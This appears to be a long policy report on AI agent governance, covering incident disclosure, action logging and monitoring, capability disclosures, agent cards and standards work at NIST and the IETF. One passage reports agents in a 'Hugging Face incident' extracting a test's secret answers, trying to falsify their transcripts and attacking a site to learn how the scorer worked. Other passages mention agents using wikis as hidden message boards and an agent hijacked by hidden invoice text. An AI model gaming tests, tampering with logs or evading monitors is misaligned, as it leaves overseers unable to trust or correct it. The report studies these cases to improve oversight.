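The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported by a fixed deadline.

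Other cases lack the dates needed to measure a delay. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) describes agents that used public wiki sites as message boards. OpenAI acknowledged the incident after Reuters had reported it. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), discussed an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant couldn't undo the change.

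### Why logs go unread

If a company has software read every action log, most of the alerts will be false, even if the software is accurate, because harmful tasks are rare. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones. Checking all of these alerts at ten minutes each would take one person about a year.

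Staff who handle such a queue face the same consent fatigue as an owner with too many approval prompts. They may respond as the people who investigated the 27 June alert did, who saw the unusual behaviour and still let it continue.

In response, OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. This reverses the approach taken on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. A logging standard that specified only fields and formats would leave each company to decide when an alert should stop an activity.

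METR has also urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with outside researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Systematic logging would add cases to the table, which has only three rows.

### Do people behave better when someone checks the log?

The clearest evidence on deterrence comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information*, a controlled trial published in JAMA Network Open in 2022. It followed 444 employees of a large academic medical centre whom monitoring software had flagged in the access logs for opening a patient's record without authorisation. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225.

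| Group | Employees | Repeated the offence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warned by email | 219 | 4 (2%) |
| Not warned | 225 | 90 (40%) |

The journal classed the trial as nonrandomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. Both groups worked under the same log, and people changed their behaviour because they learned that somebody had read it.

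An employee who gets such an email remembers it, knows the hospital can dismiss them and would be embarrassed to get another. An agent has no job to lose and may remember nothing from its last session. An operator can write "we review your actions" into an agent's instructions, but that is closer to a rule than a threat, and the agent's response depends on how its developer trained it.

The Hugging Face incident hints that agents may instead try to falsify their logs. The agents worked out how to produce the test's secret answers within hours. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so many held back from using them. The log deterred them in that narrow sense, but they didn't return to honest work. They looked for ways to falsify the transcripts, and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer made its decisions.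 At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own records.

These agents had been trained to be unusually persistent and many had impossible tasks, so a purchasing agent is unlikely to do the same. The incident still gives operators a reason to keep the log where the agent can't access it.

Logs might deter the people behind the agents more effectively than the agents themselves. An employee who expects someone to trace an agent's mistake to them may set tighter limits on the agent, and an operator may fear a customer's claim or a case like California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. But the same fear could lead a company to record less. I know of no trial that has measured either effect.

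### How many organisations can trace an action to a person?

That kind of deterrence needs a record that can be traced to a person. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by Strata Identity, only 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human in all their systems. In the industry group's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey commissioned by Aembit, 68% said their organisation couldn't clearly distinguish what agents did from what people did. Both sponsors sell products meant to fix these problems.

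The two surveys used different questions, and both record what respondents believe about their own systems. Those beliefs may be too optimistic, since few people find out that an audit trail is broken until they have to use it. A company could check its own trail in an afternoon by picking 20 agent actions at random and asking staff to name the person responsible for each.

### Testing a logging standard directly

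To test directly whether logs help explain harm, researchers could stage disputes whose causes they already know. They could simulate a bank, a firm and two agent companies, then run many versions of the forged invoice case. In some versions, the agent would misread a genuine invoice. In others, hidden text would hijack the agent, or the owner would approve the payment and later deny having done so. A few of the companies would falsify or omit records.

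Investigators who didn't know the answer would receive each case with one of three kinds of record, chosen at random: the bank's ordinary log, a default OpenTelemetry trace, or a full audit trail with receipts from an independent log. They would have a fixed time, perhaps four hours, to name the responsible party and the decisive step. Researchers should count false accusations separately from cases where investigators said they didn't know, because a detailed log could make people more confident without making them more accurate. If a better format raised the share of correct answers from 50% to 70%, a study would need roughly 90 cases per format to detect the difference reliably.

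Testing whether logs help people detect harm requires a live system. An operator could plant harmless violations in its agents' normal work, such as a payment request to a dummy account, and measure how long a person took to act. It should vary the log format and the review rule independently. Within each format, half the teams would have to pause any agent they couldn't clear within 30 minutes. If the review rule affected response time more than the format did, as the 2026 incidents suggest it might, a standard that covered only the format would omit the more important factor.

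To test deterrence, researchers could give the same agents the same tempting shortcuts and tell only some of them that someone reviews the log. They would need a second, hidden record of everything the agents did, because an agent that had learned to keep violations out of the log would otherwise look like one that had stopped committing them.

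## What should developers disclose about what an agent can do on its own?

The firm can use an action log only after its purchasing agent has acted. Before it gives the agent an inbox and a budget, it needs to know what the agent can do without asking. Others need different information. Another company's software may need a list of the jobs the agent accepts, and a clerk at the supplier may want to know whether the emails about a late delivery come from a person.

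These readers need three separate disclosures. The first is a public document that people read before they use the agent, such as a system card, in which a developer describes an AI system and its test results. The second is a small file that other software fetches when it contacts the agent. The third is a plain statement telling a person that they are dealing with an AI.

### What belongs in the public document

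The *ChatGPT agent System Card*, which OpenAI published in July 2025, lists the agent's tools, including a remote browser, a terminal where it can run code with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. A list of tools is a good place for disclosure to start, because an agent's tools limit the harm it can do. For example, a purchasing agent may be unable to transfer money itself, but if it can send messages, it can pass a password to an agent that can make the transfer.

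A disclosure should also state the widest permissions the agent can have, even if the operator expects it to use fewer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates what an agent can do separately from how much autonomy an organisation allows it. Buyers need both ratings because a less capable agent with full access may be riskier than a more capable one with read-only access.

For unattended operation, developers should disclose how long the agent can run before it stops by itself and the longest run anyone has tested. In the section on approvals, they should state which actions need a human's approval and whether ordinary code enforces this or the agent's instructions merely require it. In the section on stopping, they should list what continues after the agent stops, such as jobs it has already passed to others.

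The test results a developer discloses should come from the agent with its tools attached. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. But Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. A company that builds a purchasing agent on the model adds its own tools, instructions and safeguards, so it needs its own tests.

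System cards can also be very long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection of these documents, lists the one for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. A small firm needs something closer to a page. Here is a draft for the purchasing agent, with invented figures:

| Purchasing Agent 3.2 | Disclosure of 1 December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Tools | Reads stock records and one email inbox, sends email, orders from web shops, and passes jobs to other companies' agents. |
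| Permissions | Can spend up to €500 per order and €2,000 a month. These limits do not bind other agents that it passes jobs to. |
| Unattended operation | Runs until someone stops it. Longest test: 72 hours. |
| Needs approval | Orders above €500 and payments to new accounts. Ordinary code enforces both rules. |
| How to stop it | The stop button cancels its access within one minute. Orders already placed and jobs already passed on will continue. |
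| Tests | We gave this version 40 invoices with altered bank details, using default settings. It flagged 31. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test. |
| Known failures | It missed 9 of the 40 altered invoices. It may forward passwords it finds in emails. We have not tested it on handwritten invoices. |
| Contact | A staffed address for reporting problems, at any hour. |

The limits on other agents and the forwarding of passwords would have shown the firm how it could lose €4,800. The number of test invoices matters too, because with only 40, the agent's 22.5% miss rate could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 12% to 38%. Stating that the agent "detects most invoice fraud" would be accurate but much less useful.

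### Why one autonomy level isn't enough

Researchers have proposed several scales that would give each AI agent a single number, like the levels used for self-driving cars. A single number would make disclosure simpler, but the scales measure different things.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator at level 1 through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at level 5. It treats autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can change an agent's level without changing the model.

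*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems by how many tasks they can do alone, from a single task at A.1 to all tasks without oversight at A.5. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) focuses on handing over control. From level 3 of its scale, an agent can decide for itself when a human should take over.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves. The paper put them at only level 2 on Mirsky's scale because they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that did the same work while its owner only watched would be at level 5.

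The purchasing agent divides the scales too. Suppose it orders and pays overnight, asks the owner only about orders above €500, and doesn't notice the changed account number on the €480 invoice. None of the three papers rates such an agent, so these levels are open to argument:

| Scale | What sets the level | Likely level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 4, because the owner only approves exceptions |
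| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How many tasks the agent does alone | A.2, because it does a range of tasks |
| Mirsky | Whether the agent knows when to hand over | 2, because it asks only when a fixed rule makes it |

If the operator removed the €500 rule, the agent would rise to level 5 on the first scale and stay at the same level on the others. A low level doesn't always mean an agent is safer. This agent is low on Mirsky's scale because of a weakness that makes it more dangerous to leave unsupervised.

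The autonomy level can also change within one product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which uses Feng and colleagues' scale, rates HubSpot's Breeze agents at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is setting them up and at level 5 once they are deployed with automatic triggers. A disclosure may include a level if it names the scale and the settings, but the buyer will learn more from the approval rules.

### The file that other software reads

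Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different companies pass work to each other. Google published it in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, counts more than 150 supporting organisations. An A2A agent describes itself in an "agent card", a file at a fixed address on its operator's website. With the required fields that specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists, plus a link to documentation, the purchasing agent's card might look like this:

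```
{"name": "Purchasing Agent", "version": "3.2",
 "description": "Reorders office supplies",
 "supportedInterfaces": [{"url": "https://agents.example/a2a",
   "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true},
 "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
 "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
 "skills": [{"id": "reorder", "name": "Reorder stock",
   "description": "Orders supplies when stock runs low",
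   "tags": ["purchasing"]}],
 "documentationUrl": "https://agents.example/disclosure"}
```

The name of the `capabilities` field is misleading. Corti's developer guide *Agent cards* explains that the field covers technical features such as streaming, which means sending an answer piece by piece. In the documentation for its agents, Storyteq tells developers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or the choice of model.

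The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves these out on purpose, under a principle it calls "opaque execution": agents can work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. This lets competitors cooperate without revealing their methods, but the payment agent could read the whole card without learning about the €500 limit. The agent card that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 would have had room for tools, permissions and test results.

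The operator can point the documentation link to the full disclosure, as in the example. A machine-readable version of that page would be better, because the payment agent's software could then check the limits before accepting a job. The bank should still rely on the limits in a signed token or mandate, since an operator can write anything in a card.

Operators can sign their cards, but don't have to. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a signature helps other software check that nobody has altered the card and that it came from a recognised signer. It doesn't show how well the agent performs the skills listed.

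### What the developers of 30 agents have published

Few developers publish anything like the one-page disclosure above. To find out what they do publish, the team behind the Index used the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find 95 candidates, then chose 30 by three sets of criteria:

- **Agency:** the agent works with little oversight, pursues broad goals through at least three tool calls, can change things outside the chat, and handles varied tasks.
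- **Impact:** it attracts many searches or GitHub stars, or its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to certain industry groups.
- **Practicality:** it is publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills.

Claude Code met these criteria because it can do general work through code, but GitHub Copilot was too narrow to qualify. The final list has 12 chat products, 13 business platforms and 5 browser agents.

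Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, covering the product, the company, the technology, user control, interactions with websites and other agents, and safety. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The researchers used public information and emails from developers, and didn't test the agents.

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
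| Published results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A stable name and address range that websites can check | 7 |
| Cryptographically signed web requests | 1 |

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. These four, from three developers, are also the agents counted as having their own system cards. That count may be too high, because the Index cites a section of the card for the underlying model, Opus 4.5, for Claude Code's safety tests, and one of its case studies counts only two agents with dedicated cards.

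The gaps were concentrated in safety. The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and 135 of those were among the 240 safety fields. Claude Code had information in all eight of its safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in only one. Some entries gave little detail. HubSpot, for example, named the company that had tested its system by trying to break into it, but published neither the method nor the results.

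Four agents could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer who wants to stop one agent has to stop them all.

The team sent each developer its draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The holidays probably lowered the response rate. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had a higher response rate, which the team attributes to the academic groups it included. That edition had already found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety.

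The researchers could see only what developers had made public, so an empty field doesn't prove that a developer skipped a test. They also searched only in English and Mandarin. Their results are current to 31 December 2025, and developers have released many agents since. Model developers have kept publishing cards, and Free Systems has 28 from nine companies, mostly from 2026. But these cards describe models, so they don't supply the missing information about agents.

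### Are AI companies becoming more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored major model developers on 100 points of disclosure since 2023. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports a fall to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Those averages exaggerate the decline, because the 2025 edition made several criteria harder and added four companies, none of which scored above 32. But of the nine companies included in both years, seven scored lower in 2025, with Mistral falling by 37 points and Meta by 29. Some companies also withdrew information. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy used to train its model in the 2024 edition but not in the 2025 one.

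Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, though the researchers had approached a different set of companies. Of the nine companies scored in both years, all prepared their own reports in 2024 and seven did in 2025.

This index covers little about agents directly. Only one of its 100 indicators has agents in its name, and it covers which agent protocols a model supports. But the index shows that outside pressure can affect what companies publish. In 2024, when the researchers first asked for reports, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The effect didn't last for most companies, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness now depends mainly on how much each company values it. Neither index measured whether companies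 that disclosed more also built safer products.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

When the purchasing agent emails a supplier, it could begin, "I am an AI agent ordering for Example Ltd. To reach a person, write to the address below." The clerk then knows whom the agent represents and where to check a strange request. Most agents in the Index have no documented practice of doing this by default, and business platforms generally leave it to their customers.

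Sales experiments help explain why companies might prefer to say nothing. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, some customers learned about the bot at the start, some later and some not at all.

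Luo and colleagues found that chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers about the bot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. The calls followed a tight script, so the bot was no less competent when customers knew what it was, but they saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

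A later experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied a Chinese freight platform whose chatbot phoned 11,000 truck drivers. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if the bot identified itself as a bot, and more likely to respond if it sounded more human, for example by using interjections. Based on those results, a company that cares only about response rates would make its bot sound human and hide that it is a bot.

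The difference between 79.7% and 11% doesn't show that people have come to accept bots, because buying a financial product is a different decision from responding to an offer of freight work. Both experiments also used older technology than their publication dates might suggest, since an early version of the freight study, *Chatbots in Logistics* (2022), appeared in December 2022. Today's agents converse much better, and customers have had years to get used to AI or grow tired of it.

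Disclosure can even help in other settings. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* found that consumers responded better to advertisements when they knew ChatGPT had been involved. But an advertisement doesn't negotiate or answer questions, so this finding may not apply to an agent that phones a customer.

In the sales experiments, disclosure changed customers' behaviour, so many evidently cared whether they were talking to a machine. That is a reason to tell them, but it also gives companies a strong incentive not to, because a seller that discloses loses business to a rival that doesn't. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among companies that use bots, though they would still lose business to companies with human sales staff.

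Capability disclosures probably have a similar problem. A buyer who reads that one purchasing agent missed 9 of 40 forged invoices may choose a rival agent that misses 20 but whose developer has published nothing. Benchmark scores are easier to advertise, which fits the Index's finding that more developers publish benchmark scores than safety tests of their agents. A buyer can counter this problem by asking every vendor for results from the same test and treating a refusal as a bad result.

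### Stale documents, false claims and help for attackers

Agents change faster than the documents that describe them. Free Systems' collection has seven Anthropic model cards dated between April and September 2026, so the test results for an agent that always used the newest model could have gone out of date several times in that period. Even simple details go out of date. A2A moved agent cards to a new web address in July 2025, but Atlassian's *Agent Card schema*, last updated in August 2026, still gives the old one.

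Operators can keep most of a disclosure current with version numbers. Software can generate the list of tools and permissions from the agent's actual settings, and mark test results as out of date whenever the model, tools or instructions change. Somebody still has to pay for new tests, which is a good reason to keep them short enough to repeat.

Claims that outsiders can't check are harder to deal with. The Index found outside testing documented for only 3 of its 30 agents. But a customer can check some claims itself. Before trusting its agent with real invoices, the firm can press the stop button, attempt a €501 order and send the agent a few forged invoices.

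Anyone can also test whether an agent discloses that it is an AI. *RealityTest* (2026) gives a model a role, such as a bank's customer service representative, and has a customer ask about its identity. It tests the model with no special instruction, with "Always stay in character" and with "Never say you are AI", asking each question five times in case the answers vary. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 models in a similar way, with 19,200 responses in its main test. An operator that promises disclosure should run such tests with its own instructions, because those instructions may cause an agent not to disclose that it is an AI.

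The objection that disclosure helps attackers is stronger. A fraudster who reads that the purchasing agent misses about a fifth of forged invoices knows which firms to target. However, a determined fraudster can find this out anyway by opening an account and running the same test, which an honest customer may never think to do without disclosure. The operator can publish the failure rate and withhold the exact wording of the invoices that got through until it has fixed the problem.

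Developers can share more sensitive details with customers only. Corti already requires software to log in before reading an agent card, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* reports a recommendation to protect cards that reveal sensitive capabilities or internal addresses. But the supplier's clerk won't have a login, and neither will anyone else the agent contacts. The public page should therefore always include who operates the agent, what it can do without approval and how to report a problem.

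## Who is writing the standards, and how far have they got?

The purchasing agent's vendor would have to design its own one-page disclosure, because no standards body has set a format. For identity, it would have to choose among dozens of documents that describe how to identify an agent, written by everyone from the US government to individual engineers.

### From one person's draft to a published standard

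A specification at the IETF, the body behind OAuth, goes through three stages, and other organisations often add a fourth:

1. Anyone can submit an individual draft. The file name usually contains the author's surname, as in `draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth`. The draft expires after six months unless the author updates it.
2. A working group can adopt the draft. The name then starts with `draft-ietf` and the name of the group, as in `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. The group controls the text from then on, and may still rewrite or abandon it.
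3. If the group and the IETF's leadership approve the text, the IETF publishes it as a numbered RFC, such as RFC 9470. Some RFCs are standards, while others only give information or describe an experiment.
4. Another body may write an implementation guide, which shows how to build a working system from published standards.

*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a record format for proving to a regulator that someone kept an agent under control. The draft is labelled "Standards Track" on its first page, but that is only the status Sato hopes it will get. Sato wrote it alone, and it was due to expire on 24 November.

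A presentation at a standards meeting proves little too. At the IETF's March meeting, about 40 people in the room and 60 online attended an informal session on agent security, according to the *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*. Participants organise such side meetings themselves, and these can't adopt anything. In April a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, watched a demonstration of an identity scheme for MCP. The minutes, W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), call the scheme a "standard", although community groups can't issue W3C standards. (At the same meeting the group banned bots from its mailing list.)

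A specification's stage also doesn't show whether it is in use. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues judged WIMSE, the IETF's design for identifying software, ready for production, while NIST still called it "emerging" in August. Both can be right, since companies often build on drafts and accept that they may have to change their software later.

### What NIST has published so far

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents. The next month it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST has not proposed a new protocol for agents.

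Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, builds demonstrations with products that companies can already buy. It published its concept paper on agent identity on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. NIST named five areas of interest:

- telling agents apart from humans
- deciding what agents may do
- linking agents to the users they act for
- logging what they do
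- tracking where their instructions and data came from

The paper also asked how to make logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's identity to the human who approves an action. NIST was considering six existing standards or groups of standards, including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE. Another, SCIM, automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems. Companies could use it to retire old agents, which few organisations in Postman's survey had a process for.

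The project covers only agents inside enterprises, where the organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. NIST left external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later phase. A guide based on the first phase would help the firm manage its own purchasing agent, but would not help the bank recognise another company's payment agent.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a conference talk by Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors (*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). That shows a lot of interest, but it doesn't show that the respondents agree on what to do.

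In its post of 27 August, NIST drew on the comments and advised organisations to build on identity standards they already have. It presented OAuth and SPIFFE as ready to use for agents inside a company. It also pointed to newer work, such as Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry the details of a permission along a chain of agents and narrow that permission at each step.

NIST was less confident about human approval. It wrote that "standards may not exist to govern this challenge" and referred readers to practices that AI companies were still developing. RFC 9470, for example, doesn't cover how often to ask for approval or how to keep people from approving every request.

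On 15 September NIST finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens. They apply to tokens in general, but they are further along than anything NIST has written specifically for agents.

The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out on 27 October. It follows up on a promise in the August post to set out principles for designs that will last. Such principles can guide a design, but they are not a specification that a product can pass or fail. One reader commented in August that their own system was "remarkably NIST compliant", although NIST had not yet issued any finished requirements for agent identity.

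In the concept paper, the NIST centre promised a practice guide with working examples from NIST's laboratories. The centre normally defines a project's scope, finds collaborators, writes a draft and collects comments on it before releasing a guide, so a company that needs to give its agents identities this winter can't wait for this one.

### What the IETF has agreed to work on

Identity work is furthest along at the IETF. Its WIMSE group has a draft architecture for identifying software in general and has adopted a second document, on an AI Identity Management System (AIMS). Adoption means the group now develops AIMS together, but it is not yet a standard.

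The OAuth group has already published standards for several functions that agents need, including token exchange and detailed permission requests. Proposals to adapt these standards to agents keep arriving. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) is a guide to these proposals.

A separate proposal would create a working group for communication between agents. Its supporters presented it in Vienna on 23 July at a "birds of a feather" session (BoF), where participants discuss whether the IETF should start a group. Their main idea was a shared layer to keep track of a long job that involves several agents and a mixture of text, voice and video. Draft minutes from the IETF (2026) record these shows of hands:

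| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the IETF the right place for this? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Should it form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Would you write or review documents? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most people in the room wanted a group, but at most a quarter of those supporters could have agreed with its scope as written. The last line may be the most informative, because far fewer people offered to build the protocols than to write about them. However, the chairs added the question about building during the session, and fewer people answered it. The votes aren't binding, and the organisers moved the argument over scope to a mailing list.

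Little of this proposal concerns the four measures directly. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco, one of the presenters, expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent is authorised to do. Naveed Ihsanullah, another participant, pointed out that this division of work leaves a gap. WIMSE and OAuth credentials identify an agent while it runs, but they expire, and an auditor months later needs to know who owned the agent. Thomas Hardjono said the American Bar Association was interested in a related question, how to designate a legally liable owner.

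Another proposed group, DAWN, would standardise how agents find each other. At its July session, one participant asked whether it would use WIMSE identities, and another wanted to define trust before discovery. IETF minutes show that its charter was still under discussion and that November was the earliest target for starting work.

### The audit proposal

The IETF's work on action logs is less advanced. Kühlewind and Birkholz have proposed an audit design that would link the records of several companies. In May they asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group, and the IETF declined on 6 July, according to the document history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026).

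Kühlewind and Birkholz told the OAuth group that auditing would probably rely on the group's methods for authorisation and delegation. If two companies record a delegation in different ways, an audit format can't easily connect their records.

The IETF gave the proposal a 90-minute session at its San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda listed three use cases: an ordinary user, a company setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. It barred presentations of specific solutions and reserved half an hour to discuss the scope and charter. It also set aside ten minutes near the end for questions to the room, but it is unclear how people voted. Even strong support would only have been a step towards a working group, which could then decide whether to adopt the audit design.

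### Industry groups, Singapore and China

The OpenID Foundation, whose login standard builds on OAuth, has a community group on identity for AI. The group published South's white paper in October 2025 and answered the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's questions on 6 March 2026. In that response, OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have installed. Agents need fine-grained answers about who may do what, and much of the software that would provide these answers is still maturing.

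The FIDO Alliance, which now hosts AP2's development, is also looking for ways to give agents credentials tied to their users' identities. In August, NIST described that work as "in early phases". It could matter most for consumers, who have no IT department to set up an agent for them.

The Coalition for Secure AI released version 1.0 of its guide to agent identity on 20 March. This edition is finished, but products that follow it may not interoperate. The guide tells security teams how to apply existing methods, so it is closer to an implementation guide than to a protocol.

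Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep humans accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It covers more kinds of risk than the identity documents do, but in less technical detail.

Chinese companies do some of their standards work through the IETF. Five of the eight people who presented the agent communication proposal in July worked for China Mobile, Huawei or Alibaba. Weiqiang Cheng urged the IETF to set up groups quickly to keep pace with outside communities. If the IETF doesn't, Chinese and American companies could settle on incompatible protocols, and an agent using both would need translation at every step.

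### The stage of each document

The table below lists the main documents for each measure. "Draft" can mean anything from one person's idea to a text that a standards body has nearly finished, so the last column describes each document's status more specifically.

| Body | Measure covered | Document | Stage in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IETF | Approval | Step-up challenge (RFC 9470) | Published in 2023 |
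| IETF | Approval | Rich Authorization Requests | Published in 2023 |
| OpenID Foundation | Approval | CIBA, for approval on a separate device | Published in 2021 |
| FIDO Alliance | Approval | AP2 payment mandates | Version 0.2, in development |
| Mastercard and Google | Approval | Verifiable Intent | Draft, version 0.1 |
| IETF | Identity | OAuth token exchange | Published in 2020 |
| IETF | Identity | WIMSE architecture and AIMS | Adopted drafts |
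| IETF | Identity | Web Bot Auth | Adopted draft |
| IETF participants | Identity and permissions | Two proposals called AAuth | Individual drafts |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Permissions | MCP authorization | Published revision of July 2026, optional |
| NIST | Identity and logging | Concept paper | Draft, practice guide planned |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Identity | Agentic Identity and Access Management | Published guidance |
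| ISO/IEC | Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 | Reached its final draft by June |
| OpenTelemetry | Logging | Conventions for AI agents | "Development" status in August |
| IETF participants | Logging | Audit architecture | Individual draft, discussed in November |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Disclosure, in small part | A2A agent card | Published, version 1.0 |
| Singapore | Accountability in general | Framework for agentic AI | Published guidance |

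The published IETF and OpenID documents all date from 2023 or earlier, before most companies had agents to manage. The documents written specifically for agents are mostly drafts, guidance or new industry specifications.

### Should agents get a new protocol?

These drafts differ on whether agents need new identity protocols or only additions to the ones people and ordinary software already use.

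NIST favours adding to existing standards, since companies can already use OAuth and SPIFFE to replace shared passwords and permanent keys. A new protocol would take years to write, and banks, shops and login providers would then have to install it. Engineers have also spent years finding and repairing weaknesses in the existing standards.

The opposing view is that OAuth assumes a simpler situation, in which a person approves an app and the app uses a fixed set of permissions, whereas an agent may work on one goal for weeks, change its plan and delegate work to other agents. At the July session, Kathleen Moriarty said that OAuth had been found not to fit agents.

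In a comment under NIST's post, Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative, argued that every agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including its staff, servers and keys, so when agents from several organisations work together, a bank has to trust all of them. Hushmesh wants cryptographic links between agents, people and permissions that the bank can check for itself. Another commenter objected that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does there.

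That second objection is correct, but a new identity protocol wouldn't resolve it either, because an agent with a perfect credential could still accept the forged invoice. The case for a new protocol is stronger when work passes between companies, because of the delegation gaps that Reece listed.

Confusingly, two separate proposals are named AAuth. Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 specification, wrote one of them, and it is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White independently wrote the other as an extension of OAuth. Both file names contain "oauth", so they don't show which proposal extends OAuth. A vendor that advertises "AAuth support" should specify which proposal it supports.

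Hardt's AAuth uses a "mission" to give context to many requests that serve one goal. Suppose the firm asks its purchasing agent to keep the office supplied through December. An ordinary OAuth token might permit payments of up to €500 without recording why. A mission could connect three weeks of orders to the original request, which would help an investigator and might help a service notice a request unrelated to supplies.

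It could also create a new weakness. Ted Hardie warned in July that a token linking an action to a mission is different from a token authorising it, and that the two should stay separate. If a bank mistook the first for the second, a hijacked agent could justify almost any payment as part of keeping the office supplied.

The two approaches may be partly compatible. Flanagan separates the jobs an authorisation system has to do, including recording what the agent is meant to achieve, establishing who is involved, gathering evidence and applying a policy. A new way to record missions could therefore work alongside OAuth tokens and WIMSE identities.

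Extending existing standards looks like the better choice for agents inside one company, because the components already exist and the company controls both ends of the connection. It is not yet clear whether the same is true between companies. Stephen Farrell, another participant in July, said nobody had shown that agents could safely pass on such complicated authorisation information, and suggested that the IETF wait for a working demonstration before deciding which gaps to fill. That seems sensible, though companies will meanwhile connect their agents in whatever way works, and some of those methods will be hard to remove.
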